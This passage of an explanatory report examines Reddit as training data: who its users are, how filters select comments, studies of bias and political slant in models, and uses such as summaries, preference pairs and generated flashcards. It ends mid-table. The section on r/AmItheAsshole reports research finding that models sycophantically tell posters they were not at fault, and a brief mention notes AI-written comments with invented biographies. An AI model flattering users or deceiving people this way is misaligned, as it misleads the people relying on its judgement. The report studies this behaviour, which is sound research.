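These are shares of each group, so they have to be weighted by the size of the group to show who makes up Reddit's users. Men are about 49% of US adults, which gives

$$\text{men among users} = \frac{0.49 \times 27}{0.49 \times 27 + 0.51 \times 23} \approx 53\%$$

By the same method, adults under 30 make up about a third of adult users if they are a fifth of all adults. Reddit use now differs far more by education than by sex, with college graduates three times as likely to use the site as people who stopped at high school.

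The number of users is less certain. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* put the share of adults who use Reddit at 26%. Verasight's *Fewer than half of Americans use Reddit* put it at 45% the same summer, using a panel recruited partly through targeting like that used in online advertising. People who answer surveys online probably use more websites than people who answer by post or telephone.

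Pew surveys only Americans, but by 2025 more than half of Reddit's daily users lived outside the United States. Reddit reports the number of these users but no comparable data on their age, sex or education.

### The 2016 figures

Papers on training data usually quote an older Pew survey. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a well-known critique of large language models, used it to argue that GPT-2's training data came from a narrow group. The paper reports that 67% of US Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29.

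Other sources give different versions of these figures. Fortune (2016) reported about 70% men and 56% aged 18 to 29 when the survey came out. Pew Research Center's *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site* gives 71% and 59%, but only for users who get news on Reddit. Of these users, 47% called themselves liberal and 13% conservative.

The date matters more than the differences between versions. Only 4% of US adults used Reddit in 2016, according to Pew's page (Fortune reported 7% of online adults). If 70% of that 4% were men, then 2.8% of all adults were male Reddit users and 1.2% were female Reddit users. The 2026 figures give about 13% and 12%. As a percentage of all adults, female users therefore grew about tenfold and male users almost fivefold.

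Some of this change could come from the surveys themselves. Pew Research Center interviewed people by phone until 2023 and has since used web and mail as well, and it advises caution in comparing the two periods. The early samples also contained few Reddit users. In Pew's 2013 survey, 15% of male internet users under 30 used Reddit, compared with 5% of women that age. But only 6% of all internet users in the survey of 2,252 adults used Reddit, so the sample included at most 135 Reddit users.

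The figures that apply to a corpus depend on its dates. Pushshift's archive held 1.65 billion comments up to May 2015 and 5.6 billion up to April 2019, so about 70% of the comments available to BlenderBot and PLATO-2 dated from the four years after May 2015. The 2016 figures are a fair guide to Reddit's American users in that period. Axios (2018) reported that in 2018 Reddit still had by far the most male audience of any platform Pew asked about.

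Dolma's Reddit text runs to March 2023. If people kept posting at the 2019 rate of five million comments a day, more than half of the comments available to Dolma's developers were written after April 2019. The share of US adults using Reddit rose from 11% in 2019 to 22% in 2023. Dolma's commenters were therefore probably less male than BlenderBot's, but the figures for 2026 are too recent to describe them.

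### Readers, account holders and commenters

Reddit's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), drafted for its stock market listing, reports more than 500 million visitors in December 2023 and an average of 73.1 million daily users in the last three months of that year. Anyone can read most of Reddit without an account, but commenting and voting require one.

Few of those daily users can have commented. If the number of comments had doubled since 2019, to ten million a day, there would be about one for every seven daily users. Because some people write several, fewer than one in seven would have commented.

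By the third quarter of 2026, Reddit had 130.3 million daily users. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, reports that fewer people now arrive from search engines, and that Reddit warned this number could fall by a low-double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter. Such a drop would hardly affect the supply of training text, because most people who arrive from a search read an answer and leave.

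It will also become harder to tell readers from members. On its earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Reddit said it planned to stop reporting logged-in and logged-out users separately during 2026.

### How much do the heaviest commenters write?

Gaffney and Matias's work on gaps in the dumps allows a rough estimate. They calculated that about 2% of users had written so much that at least one of their comments was more likely than not to be missing. With 0.043% of comments missing, that takes *n* comments, where

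$$1 - (1 - 0.00043)^n = 0.5$$

so *n* is about 1,600. The average user in their sample had written 96.6 comments, so 100 users wrote 9,660 between them. The top two wrote at least 1,600 each, or 3,200 together. The most active 2% therefore wrote at least a third of all the comments, and probably a good deal more, because 1,600 is only the minimum for membership of that group.

A bot filter that removed the most active 2% of accounts would delete at least a third of the data.

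It also means that the survey percentages can't be read as shares of text. For any group *g*, with a share *u* of users who each write *c* comments of average length *l*,

$$\text{share of text} = \frac{u_g\, c_g\, l_g}{\sum_k u_k\, c_k\, l_k}$$

Men's share of Reddit's users can differ from their share of its text. Suppose men are 53% of users and, to use an invented figure, write twice as many comments each as women, of the same length. Men would then write 69% of the text, about what a reader of the 2016 survey would have guessed. If women instead wrote twice as many comments each as men, men would write 36%. A survey also counts someone who has been a member for ten years only once, while a corpus contains all ten years of that person's comments.

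### Guessing who wrote a comment

Pushshift's records contain a username but no age or sex, so researchers look for comments in which people describe themselves. Someone asking for relationship advice might write "I (25F)", meaning a 25-year-old woman. Many subreddits also let members display a short label, called flair, beside their names. *PANDORA Talks* used such self-descriptions to label more than 10,000 authors with personality types and, for some, age, gender and location.

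The people this method finds aren't typical. The Reddit users in PANDORA wrote 16.6 million English comments, or up to 1,600 each on average, about 17 times the average in Gaffney and Matias's sample. That is partly because people who comment often have more chances to mention their age or job. The method also finds more people in subreddits where such details are customary. For example, it would find more in an advice forum, where members give their age in the first line, than in a chess forum, where they may never have a reason to.

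Ages and genders taken from users' posts can also be wrong. A program that searches for "25F" can pick up the age and gender of the writer's girlfriend instead of the writer's own. A user who wrote "I'm 19" in 2012 was about 30 by the end of the period Dolma covers. Some people lie, and the AI-written comments from the Zurich experiment included invented biographies.

Even evenly spread mistakes distort the totals. Suppose a classifier trained on self-descriptions labels men and women correctly with the same probability *a*, and women's true share of the authors is *p*. The measured share is then

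$$m = pa + (1-p)(1-a)$$

With *p* at 30% and *a* at 85%, the measured share of women is 36%. The classifier's errors move every measurement towards 50%, so a site with few women looks more balanced than it is. Researchers who know *a* can correct this by solving the equation for *p*. But they usually measure *a* on people who stated their gender, and the classifier may be less accurate for everyone else.

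### What do people write about?

Most of Reddit's millions of subreddits are tiny. *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms* (Waller and Anderson, 2021) covers 5.1 billion comments from the 10,000 or so most active subreddits. Based on Pushshift's totals for April 2019, these make up about 0.3% of all subreddits but contain roughly 90% of the comments.

Games, sport and general chat dominated the top of the list in 2015. Pew counted comments for May, June and September of that year, and its ten busiest subreddits break down like this:

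| Kind of subreddit | Number in the top ten |
|---|---|
| General interest, such as r/funny and r/videos | 4 |
| Video games | 2 |
| Sport | 2 |
| News (r/news was ninth and r/worldnews tenth) | 2 |

US politics took up less of Reddit than the site's reputation suggests. Pew found just over 350,000 comments naming a presidential candidate in those three months, written by about 100,000 people. Reddit had averaged 18 million comments a month since October 2007 and was well above that average by 2015, so fewer than 0.7% of comments named a candidate. Pew designed its software to miss some mentions rather than count false matches, such as "trump" in a comment about bridge. Plenty of political argument names no candidate, and the election was more than a year away. Still, training data drawn from that summer's comments would contain far more about games and sport than about US politics.

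What people post on Reddit has changed several times. In *Evolution of Reddit*, Singer, Flöck and colleagues (2014) examined submissions from 2008 to 2012 and found that the site was shifting from mainly linking to other websites towards pictures and text of its own. A single event can also dominate a forum for months, as the GameStop short squeeze did on r/wallstreetbets in 2021.

Even a busy subreddit is a very small part of a full Reddit dump. The 12.1 million comments in the r/antiwork study equal about two and a half days of Reddit's output at the 2019 rate. Developers who want a model to learn about a subject as specialised as labour disputes or knitting can't count on the full archive to contain much about it.

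### How subreddits sort by age, gender and politics

The choice of topics also affects whose writing is in the data. Waller and Anderson measured this connection using only the overlap in commenters between subreddits, without any information about individual users.

They gave each subreddit a vector, a list of numbers, and trained the vectors so that subreddits with similar commenters ended up close together. The technique came from language research, where words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Next, they picked two subreddits that were alike except for one social trait. For gender they used r/AskMen and r/AskWomen, for age r/teenagers and r/RedditForGrownups, and for US politics r/democrats and r/Conservative. An algorithm added further pairs that differed in the same way, and the average difference gave a direction *d*:

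$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(b_i - a_i), \qquad \text{score}(s) = v_s \cdot d$$

Here *a* and *b* are the vectors of the two subreddits in a pair, and *v* is the vector of the subreddit being scored. A make-up forum scores high on the gender direction if its commenters post in the same subreddits as r/AskWomen commenters, even if none of them mentions being a woman.

The scores are relative, so a subreddit far towards the r/AskWomen end has a larger share of women than most of Reddit, but it could still have had a male majority when most users were men. The method also doesn't directly measure anything about individual commenters.

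Waller and Anderson's analysis of 14 years of Reddit comments showed a sharp rise in political polarization around the 2016 US election, when a much larger share of political discussion took place in strongly partisan subreddits. Individual users rarely became more extreme. New users accounted for a disproportionate part of the shift, and the 2016 rise came entirely from changes in right-wing activity.

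So a corpus can change politically from one year to the next even if its older contributors don't change. Cleaning can then undo the change. In June 2020, Reddit banned r/The_Donald, the largest pro-Trump subreddit, on the same day as the left-wing r/ChapoTrapHouse. BlenderBot's data predates the bans. Dolma covers 2016, but its blocklist presumably includes both subreddits, which would remove most of what r/The_Donald's members wrote there that year.

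### What does a minimum score select?

Dolma keeps a comment only if its score is at least 3. A comment starts at 1 because Reddit counts the author's own upvote, so it needs at least two more upvotes than downvotes from other people. Soldaini and colleagues wanted to avoid angry arguments, noted that low-scoring comments tend to be deep inside a thread, and cited WebText as a precedent.

Deeper comments tend to score lower partly because they are posted later. A comment posted ten minutes after the submission can collect votes from everyone who opens the thread that day. A reply posted the next morning, seven levels down, may be read only by the person it answers, so its score could stay at 1 even if it is the best comment in the thread.

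Early upvotes also attract more upvotes. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this on another news discussion site by giving randomly chosen comments one upvote as soon as they appeared. Those comments scored 25% higher on average than comments left alone. Their text was no better on average, so part of a comment's score depends on chance.

The rule also favours comments that a subreddit's members agree on, because downvotes cancel upvotes. It removes a comment with 500 upvotes and 499 downvotes, which has a score of 1, but keeps one with three upvotes and no downvotes.

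Jokes also score well, probably because a reader can enjoy one and vote in a couple of seconds. This affects Dolma less because its 500-character minimum removes one-liners whatever their score. It would have a much larger effect if a developer filtered BlenderBot's short comments by score.

Audience size may have the largest effect. A mediocre remark in a subreddit with millions of readers easily reaches a score of 3, while an expert answer in one with 200 readers often doesn't. The rule probably also discards more from Reddit's first years, when the site had fewer voters. The dump preserves each comment's score at the time of copying, so a comment that Pushshift collected within hours may have reached 3 only after it was copied.

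A minimum-score rule can work against a minimum-length rule, as an invented example shows. A football subreddit has 90,000 comments and a home-repair subreddit has 10,000. Football fans mostly write short reactions, so 5% of their comments reach 500 characters, against 30% of the repair comments. But the football subreddit is busier, so 40% of its long comments reach a score of 3, against 15% of the long repair comments.

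| Invented figures | Football | Repair | Repair's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 90,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| At least 500 characters | 4,500 | 3,000 | 40% |
| Also a score of at least 3 | 1,800 | 450 | 20% |

The length rule quadruples the repair subreddit's share, and the score rule then halves it, so the final mix looks fairly close to the original. Together, the two rules remove 98% of the football comments and more than 95% of the repair comments, including 2,550 long answers about plumbing and wiring that too few people voted on.

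A maximum of about 500 characters, as in BlenderBot, with no score rule, would keep about 85,500 and 7,000 comments from the same two subreddits. Repair's share would fall to just under 8%. To preserve the original balance, a developer could set a separate score threshold for each subreddit, for instance by keeping the top quarter of its comments. That would remove the advantage of a large audience, though early comments and majority opinions would still have an advantage within each subreddit.

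## Do Reddit's demographic and topical biases reach the models?

Reddit's text contains measurable biases about women, religions and ethnic groups, and at least one chatbot trained on it shows some similar ones. It is much harder to show that the chatbot learned them from Reddit. Newspapers, books and other websites contain many of the same stereotypes, and most models have trained on those too. People who say that a model "got its bias from Reddit" are making three claims at once, and each needs its own evidence:

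| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Reddit's text contains the bias | a measurement of the text, plus the same measurement of other text if the claim is that Reddit is worse |
| A model trained on Reddit shows the bias | a test of the model itself |
| Reddit caused the model's bias | two models that differ only in whether they trained on Reddit |

### Word associations in four subreddits

Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit*, measured the text. They trained a separate set of word vectors on the comments of each of four subreddits, so that words used in similar contexts had similar vectors. To study gender, they averaged the vectors of words such as "she" and "daughter" to get a point *f*, and those of words such as "he" and "son" to get a point *m*. They then scored every other word *w*:

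$$\text{bias}(w) = \cos(w, f) - \cos(w, m)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. A word with a positive score therefore tends to appear in the same contexts as words for women.

In r/TheRedPill, a forum about "sexual strategy" for men, "casual" and "flirtatious" were among the adjectives closest to women, and "visionary" and "tactician" were among those closest to men. When the researchers grouped the words by meaning, the women's groups were mostly about bodies, sex and looks, and the men's were about power, egoism and toughness. r/dating_advice covers a similar subject but bans sexist remarks. Its associations were weaker, and unflattering words, such as "irresponsible" and "unreliable", were closer to men.

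In r/atheism, many of the words closer to Islam than to Christianity were about crime and violence, while those closer to Christianity included "presbyterian" and "evolutionary". In r/The_Donald, "undocumented" and "illegal" were among the words that most distinguished Hispanic surnames from white ones.

Associating a word with a group doesn't necessarily express an opinion of that group. For example, "misogynistic" was closer to men in r/dating_advice, perhaps because members were complaining about misogynistic men. The method also doesn't distinguish "they are dangerous" from "they aren't dangerous".

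These results also don't show that Reddit is worse than other sources. Ferrer and colleagues ran three standard tests of gender stereotypes on word vectors from Google News. All three were significant, linking men with careers and women with family, men with maths and women with arts, and men with science and women with arts. In r/TheRedPill, only the career and family stereotype was significant. That subreddit supplied about 150 million words, against 100 billion for Google News, so its vectors are noisier and a weak stereotype is easier to miss. Still, a model that associates women with family could easily have learned this from newspapers.

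### How RedditBias tests a chatbot

In *RedditBias*, Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021) tested the smallest DialoGPT model. They started with lists of words for five pairs of groups, such as Muslims and Christians, and lists of negative stereotypes about the minority in each pair. They combined each word for the minority with each stereotype, searched Pushshift for comments containing the combination, and kept those under 150 characters.

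Many of these comments weren't biased. Someone might write that a friend "just thinks all blacks are criminals", which criticises the friend. The researchers therefore also extracted a shorter phrase from each comment, consisting of the group's name and the seven words on either side, and three annotators judged the comment and the phrase separately. This produced 6,872 biased phrases. A fourth person relabelled 100 of the candidates and agreed with the others moderately well.

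Next, they replaced the minority's name in each phrase with the majority's, so "that Muslim is dangerous" became "that Christian is dangerous". They measured DialoGPT's perplexity on both versions. If the model finds the stereotype more predictable, the original has the lower perplexity. After dropping pairs with extreme values, they calculated

$$t = \frac{\text{mean perplexity of originals} - \text{mean perplexity of swapped phrases}}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

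Suppose the originals average 80, the swapped phrases average 90 and the standard error is 4. Then *t* is −2.5, which is significant, because with this many phrases chance alone produces a value beyond about ±2 only 5% of the time. The results for DialoGPT were:

| Groups compared | Biased phrases collected | Direction of DialoGPT's bias | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews and Christians | 1,196 | stereotyped | yes |
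| Muslims and Christians | 1,191 | stereotyped | yes |
| Women and men | 2,026 | stereotyped | no |
| Black and white people | 1,270 | opposite | no |
| LGBTQ and straight people | 1,189 | opposite | no |

Barikeri and colleagues think DialoGPT's blocklist explains the pattern. They suggest that prejudice about race and sexual orientation usually comes with explicitly offensive language, which the blocklist removed, while religious stereotypes are often expressed without it. This fits the evidence on offensive content, where filters removed the swearing but not the offensive meaning. But the researchers didn't test a model trained without the blocklist.

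The test may also exaggerate bias. Every original phrase came from a real Reddit comment, and DialoGPT may have been trained on some of them, while hardly anyone wrote the swapped versions. Swapping can also make a phrase odd for reasons unrelated to prejudice, for example if the rest of it mentions a mosque. And DialoGPT may assign "Christians" a lower probability than "Muslims" in this kind of sentence, whatever comes next. Swapping the names in neutral phrases as well would show how much of the difference comes from the words themselves.

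### Does removing the bias spoil the conversation?

Barikeri and colleagues then tried four ways of removing the biases, each of which trained DialoGPT further on the biased phrases. Two of them, hard debiasing and counterfactual augmentation, removed both religious biases. Hard debiasing finds the direction in the model's word vectors that separates the two groups, and penalises the model when a stereotype such as "dangerous" lies along it. Counterfactual augmentation, which is simpler, trains the model on each phrase and a version with the groups swapped, so "dangerous" appears equally often with both.

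The researchers tested the effect on dialogue with two tasks. In one, the model had to track what a customer had asked for, and the original DialoGPT had an F1 score of 94.4%. In the other, the model had to reply to Reddit conversations, and the researchers compared its replies with human ones using a form of BLEU.

| Version | Tracking, after removing bias about Jews | Tracking, after removing bias about Muslims | Replies, after removing bias about Jews |
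|---|---|---|---|
| Original DialoGPT | 94.4% | 94.4% | 1.58 |
| Hard debiasing | 94.2% | 88.1% | 1.59 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 94.6% | 94.8% | 1.50 |

The researchers conclude that both methods preserve the model's conversational ability. That seems right for counterfactual augmentation, but hard debiasing lowered the tracking score by six points in one case. A method that failed to remove both religious biases did far more damage when applied to racial bias, reducing the tracking score to 68.7%.

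When DialoGPT initially had no significant bias, all four debiasing methods tended to overcorrect. For example, the model then associated "criminal" more with white people. Developers therefore need to measure a bias before and after they try to remove it.

None of this shows where DialoGPT's religious biases came from. DialoGPT is a variant of GPT-2, so running the same test on GPT-2 would show whether the biases existed before training on Reddit comments, but Barikeri and colleagues tested only DialoGPT.

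### Has anyone trained a model with and without Reddit?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of social bias in models trained with and without Reddit. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) came closest in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They gathered left-wing, right-wing and neutral text from both Reddit and news sites, making six collections of similar size. The neutral Reddit text came from subreddits that aren't about politics. They also used a classifier to remove hateful content. Then they trained copies of RoBERTa and GPT-2 further on each collection.

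To measure how training on Reddit and news text changed the models' political leanings, the researchers gave them the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online quiz that scores people from −10 to 10 on social and economic questions. RoBERTa started with a social score of 2.97, on the conservative side, and scored −3.03 after training on left-wing subreddits. Most of the other shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 and its economic score by 0.90, while news text moved them by 0.64 and 0.61.

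This is good evidence that the politics of Reddit text can affect a model, because the copies differed only in the text they were given. Comparing left-wing with right-wing Reddit also controls for the site's general style. The researchers had already removed hateful text, so the experiment also shows that filtering out offensive content can leave a political slant in place.

The slant also affected hate speech detection when Feng and colleagues trained the RoBERTa copies for that task. The left-wing Reddit copy scored 89.8 on hate speech about Black people, and the right-wing copy scored 88.0. On hate speech about white people, the right-wing copy scored 86.9 and the left-wing copy 85.1. These differences are small, but a moderation system that checks millions of posts would make many extra mistakes about one group or the other.

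The experiment doesn't show how an ordinary Reddit dump affects a model. A dump mixes left-wing, right-wing and unpolitical subreddits, whose effects may partly cancel out. A general model also trains on far more text from other sources, whereas Feng and colleagues used only the partisan text in the last stage of training their copies. Critics of the quiz object to its vague statements and unclear scoring.

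The missing experiment is feasible because Dolma is public and stores its Reddit text separately. Someone could train one small model on all of Dolma and another with the Reddit text replaced by the same amount of web text. Outsiders can't run this experiment on commercial models because, as *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) points out, they have no access to the training data.

Similar biases also appear without Reddit. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) examined a collection of Wikipedia articles and books, and a smaller mixed collection. Both mentioned men more than women, and models trained on them had a male-centred bias. Training on Reddit may well strengthen such a bias.

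### Did Reddit's young men shape GPT-2?

The best-known argument that Reddit's users skew language models concerns the links they post rather than their comments. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that large web collections overrepresent dominant viewpoints. Their example is GPT-2, which was trained on pages linked from Reddit, whose American users were mostly young men in a 2016 Pew survey. They add that OpenAI filtered the web pages for GPT-3 with a classifier that favoured pages similar to GPT-2's training data, so the same preferences could carry over to GPT-3.

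The survey is from about the right period, but it describes everyone who used the site, while WebText depended on the users who posted links and voted on them. Nobody surveyed this group, and its share of men could have been higher or lower than among users overall.

The bigger problem is that Reddit's users chose the pages in WebText but did not necessarily write them, so the figures on users' age and sex don't describe the people who wrote them. If a 22-year-old man links to a newspaper article by a 50-year-old woman, the text added to WebText is hers. Users' choices could still affect which subjects and viewpoints WebText contained, and perhaps it had more pages about video games and fewer about childcare than a random sample of the web.

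Measuring whether users' choices skewed the text would require comparing the linked pages with similar pages that nobody had linked to, and Bender and colleagues don't report such a comparison. They do cite a study of WebText, GPT-2's training data, that found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 linked from subreddits that Reddit later banned. These are only about 3.4% and 0.8% of WebText's roughly eight million documents.

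Reddit's preferences influence GPT-3 even less, because the classifier's examples of good text also included Wikipedia and books. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured what else the filter removed.

Feng and colleagues compared existing models and found that GPT models were generally less socially conservative than BERT models. They suggest that this is because BERT models learned more from books, while later models learned more from web text such as WebText. Reddit's young readership might well prefer liberal pages. But the comparison is only weak evidence of Reddit's influence, because the two families differ in many other ways. A model that gives liberal answers on a political quiz may also still make sexist or racist associations. Overall, there is good reason to suspect that WebText was skewed, but this doesn't establish how, or by how much.

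### Whose politics do newer models share?

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared models with the data they trained on. They chose three families of open models whose pretraining data doesn't overlap, sampled documents from each collection, and used language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral:

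| Training data | Used for | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | pretraining Olmo 3 | 1.77 |
| RefinedWeb | pretraining Falcon 2 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | pretraining Pythia | 2.55 |
| Example conversations | fine-tuning Olmo 3 | 6.28 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | fine-tuning Olmo 3 | 4.46 |

They also measured how strongly each collection and each model supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter limits on migration. The models' positions closely followed those in their data, with an average correlation of 0.88.

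It is tempting to conclude that each model got its politics from its own data. But the pretraining collections also had very similar positions to each other, with an average correlation of 0.96. If a model correlates at 0.88 with its own data, and that data correlates at 0.96 with another collection, then the model's correlation with a collection it never trained on must be at least

$$0.88 \times 0.96 - \sqrt{(1 - 0.88^2)(1 - 0.96^2)} \approx 0.71$$

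A high correlation between a model's politics and Reddit's wouldn't show that Reddit was the source, because the model's politics would probably also match those of several other large collections of English text. Ceron and colleagues warn that their result doesn't show what caused the models' positions.

The Pile has the highest ratio of the three pretraining collections, and it includes OpenWebText2, the public collection of pages linked from Reddit. This is consistent with Reddit's voters favouring left-leaning pages. But OpenWebText2 is only one of the Pile's many parts, and Ceron and colleagues don't report a separate ratio for each part.

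They also found that Olmo 3's fine-tuning data contained less political text than its pretraining data, but that text leaned much further left. The model already leaned left before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't be the only cause of its lean. A test of a finished chatbot therefore measures the combined effects of pretraining and fine-tuning.

Researchers can also deliberately change a model's biases in later training. *Queens are Powerful too* (2019) describes a dialogue model pretrained on about 2.2 billion Reddit examples. The researchers fine-tuned it on other conversations, with labels showing how gendered each reply was. By changing the label, they could make the model's replies far more or less gendered, with little change in how closely the replies matched human ones.

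### Do models judge people as Reddit does?

r/AmItheAsshole has become a popular test of models' moral judgement. People describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and the replies use standard abbreviations such as YTA ("you're the asshole") and NTA ("not the asshole"). This gives researchers thousands of real dilemmas with human verdicts.

Models usually judge people more leniently than Reddit does. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested models on 2,000 posts in which the subreddit had found the poster at fault. On average, the models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51% of cases. *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2025) also found that five models were more lenient than the subreddit on 847 posts, and that translating a post could change a model's verdict.

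A model can be this lenient and still appear to agree with Reddit. Suppose the subreddit clears the author in 70% of posts. A model that clears 95% of those authors and 51% of the ones Reddit blames would match the subreddit's verdict 81% of the time (0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 49%). High agreement may therefore arise mostly because both usually side with the author.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, avoided this problem by measuring the spread of opinion. For each of 1,618 dilemmas, they compared the share of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that did. The best single models, all from OpenAI, were off by 25 percentage points on average. These models did well when commenters nearly all agreed, but were off by about 34 points when commenters were evenly split, often because they gave the same verdict every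 time. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports the same pattern for decisions about who should receive a scarce resource.

The models' reasons were also less varied than those of Reddit's commenters. The ten most common values in the models' reasons, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all value mentions, while the commenters' top ten made up 35.2%.

Russo and colleagues told models to answer as members of the subreddit with a given age and gender, or with an age, gender and political leaning estimated from the subreddits where real commenters posted. Neither version did better than simply asking the best models. If the models had simply absorbed the views of Reddit's average user, these prompts might have been expected to bring back some of the variety.

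Verdicts also depend on how researchers ask. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 posts from early 2025, along with edited versions. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, reversed or changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is about as often as the models changed their minds when asked the same thing twice. Retelling the story from another point of view, without the subreddit's usual phrases, changed 24.3%. When the researchers varied the instructions instead, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict, a model gave the same verdict under all three versions only 35.7% of the time. A claim that a model agrees with Reddit on some percentage of cases is therefore partly a claim about the prompt. (The four models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind those of late 2026.)

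### Why a match doesn't identify the source

A model could agree perfectly with r/AmItheAsshole and still have learned its moral judgments elsewhere. Most people think it is wrong to steal from a friend, and most novels, advice columns and religious texts reflect that view. Agreement is highest when commenters are nearly unanimous, and in those cases other sources are most likely to contain the same judgment.

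A model that disagrees with Reddit's verdicts may still have learned from them. Developers fine-tune chatbots on answers that people like, and people probably like hearing that they were right. A model could therefore have learned Reddit's harsher verdicts in pretraining and then learned to be nicer in fine-tuning. Testing the same model on the same posts before and after fine-tuning would help to separate the effects of the two stages.

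Russo and colleagues' study also hints that models have learned a lot about r/AmItheAsshole. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post without the forum's language and structure, then asked it three times whether the result seemed to come from the subreddit. It said yes at least once for all but 7.2% of the posts. But the researchers don't report asking the same question about dilemmas from elsewhere, so the model might say yes to any story about a family conflict.

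A model can also recognise a forum without sharing its opinions. The best evidence that a model learned something from Reddit is a detail that hardly exists anywhere else, such as the r/counting usernames in OpenAI's vocabulary. A common opinion, such as that a guest should have offered to help with the dishes, is weaker evidence because the model could have learned it almost anywhere.

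## How is Reddit data used now, and who can still get it?

Developers now use Reddit less to teach models how to chat and more as raw material for summaries, ranked answers and exam questions. The data has become harder to get. Reddit ended free bulk access in 2023, sells licences to companies such as Google and OpenAI, and plans to close its public interface in March 2027.

### BlenderBot with and without fine-tuning

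In 2020, Roller and colleagues already treated Reddit as only a starting point. They pretrained BlenderBot on it, then fine-tuned the model on crowdsourced two-person conversations. These included the friendly chats described earlier and conversations in which one speaker looked things up in Wikipedia.

To measure the difference, crowdworkers chatted with each model for at least 14 turns. Others then read one of these chats beside a chat with Google's Meena, or beside one between two people, and chose the speaker they would rather talk to for a long time:

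| Model | Preferred to Meena | Preferred to a person |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters, Reddit only | 53% | 36% |
| 90 million parameters, fine-tuned | 61% | 42% |
| 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 75% | 49% |
| The same model with no minimum reply length | 50% | 21% |

The small fine-tuned model did better than a Reddit-only model 30 times its size, though nobody compared the two directly. But fine-tuning wasn't enough by itself. Without a rule that made its replies at least 20 tokens long, the best model only tied with Meena (last row).

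Fine-tuning also made the replies less offensive. When the 90-million-parameter model had been trained only on Reddit, a classifier flagged 17.8% of its replies to Reddit conversations, compared with 9.5% after fine-tuning. On the friendly crowdsourced conversations, the rate fell from 12.1% to 1.6%.

The fine-tuned model kept asking the same questions, which was a new fault. It used the phrase "Do you have" 110 times in its 100 conversations, compared with 6 times in the same amount of human chat. Roller and colleagues blame the way the model searches for probable sentences. The fine-tuning data probably contributed, since strangers paid to get to know each other ask a lot of questions about hobbies and pets.

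### Summaries written by Reddit users

Many Reddit users end long posts with "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") and a one- or two-sentence summary. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used about 123,000 of these posts, more than half of them from r/relationships.

A model that imitates these summaries also learns their faults, because some are jokes and others leave out the main point. The researchers therefore paid people to compare two summaries of the same post, and trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the choice. It gives each summary a score *r*, and the predicted probability that people prefer summary *a* to summary *b* is

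$$p(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

A lead of one point means a probability of 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%. The researchers then trained the summarising model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to earn high scores. People preferred its summaries to those written by the Reddit users 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that only imitated the users, the figure was 43%.

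Developers later trained general chatbots in much the same way. Reddit supplied the posts for this experiment, but the preferences came from paid labellers.

### Are votes a good substitute for paid judgments?

Reddit's votes are a free source of data on which answers people prefer. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 question-and-answer subreddits, such as r/AskCulinary and r/legaladvice. Both comments in a pair answer the same post, and the one with the higher score counts as the better answer.

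Older comments have had more time to collect votes, so the dataset includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. Suppose comments A and B reply to the same post, A at nine o'clock and B at eleven. If A ends up with 30 points and B with 45, B counts as better. If the scores are reversed, the dataset leaves the pair out, since A may have scored higher only because it was posted earlier.

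This removes the simplest advantage of posting early but leaves other problems with votes. An early upvote still attracts more upvotes, as the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues showed. Reddit also blurs its scores, so a lead of 45 to 44 means nothing. (The dataset records the ratio between the two scores, so developers can keep only the clear wins.)

The bigger problem is that votes don't show why people cast them. People may upvote a comment because it is correct, funny or kind, or because it agrees with them. Most readers of r/legaladvice aren't lawyers, so a confident wrong answer can get more upvotes than a careful right one. A reward model trained on these pairs learns what a subreddit's readers like, and a chatbot trained to score well on that reward model learns to write what those readers like.

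### How Olmo 3 turns threads into exam questions

The Allen Institute for AI included Reddit users' own words in Dolma, its 2024 training dataset. The training data for its more recent model, Olmo 3, includes questions that another language model generated from Reddit threads. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls this set of questions Reddit-to-Flashcards.

The developers selected subreddits on academic subjects, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrite pairs of submissions and comments as multiple-choice questions with answers, in seven formats for variety. In an invented example, someone asks why ice floats, and a commenter explains that water expands as it freezes. The flashcard might contain the question of which property of ice makes it float, with lower density among the four options.

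Here is how this compares with Dolma:

| | Dolma | Olmo 3's flashcards |
|---|---|---|
| Subreddits | all except a blocklist | academic ones |
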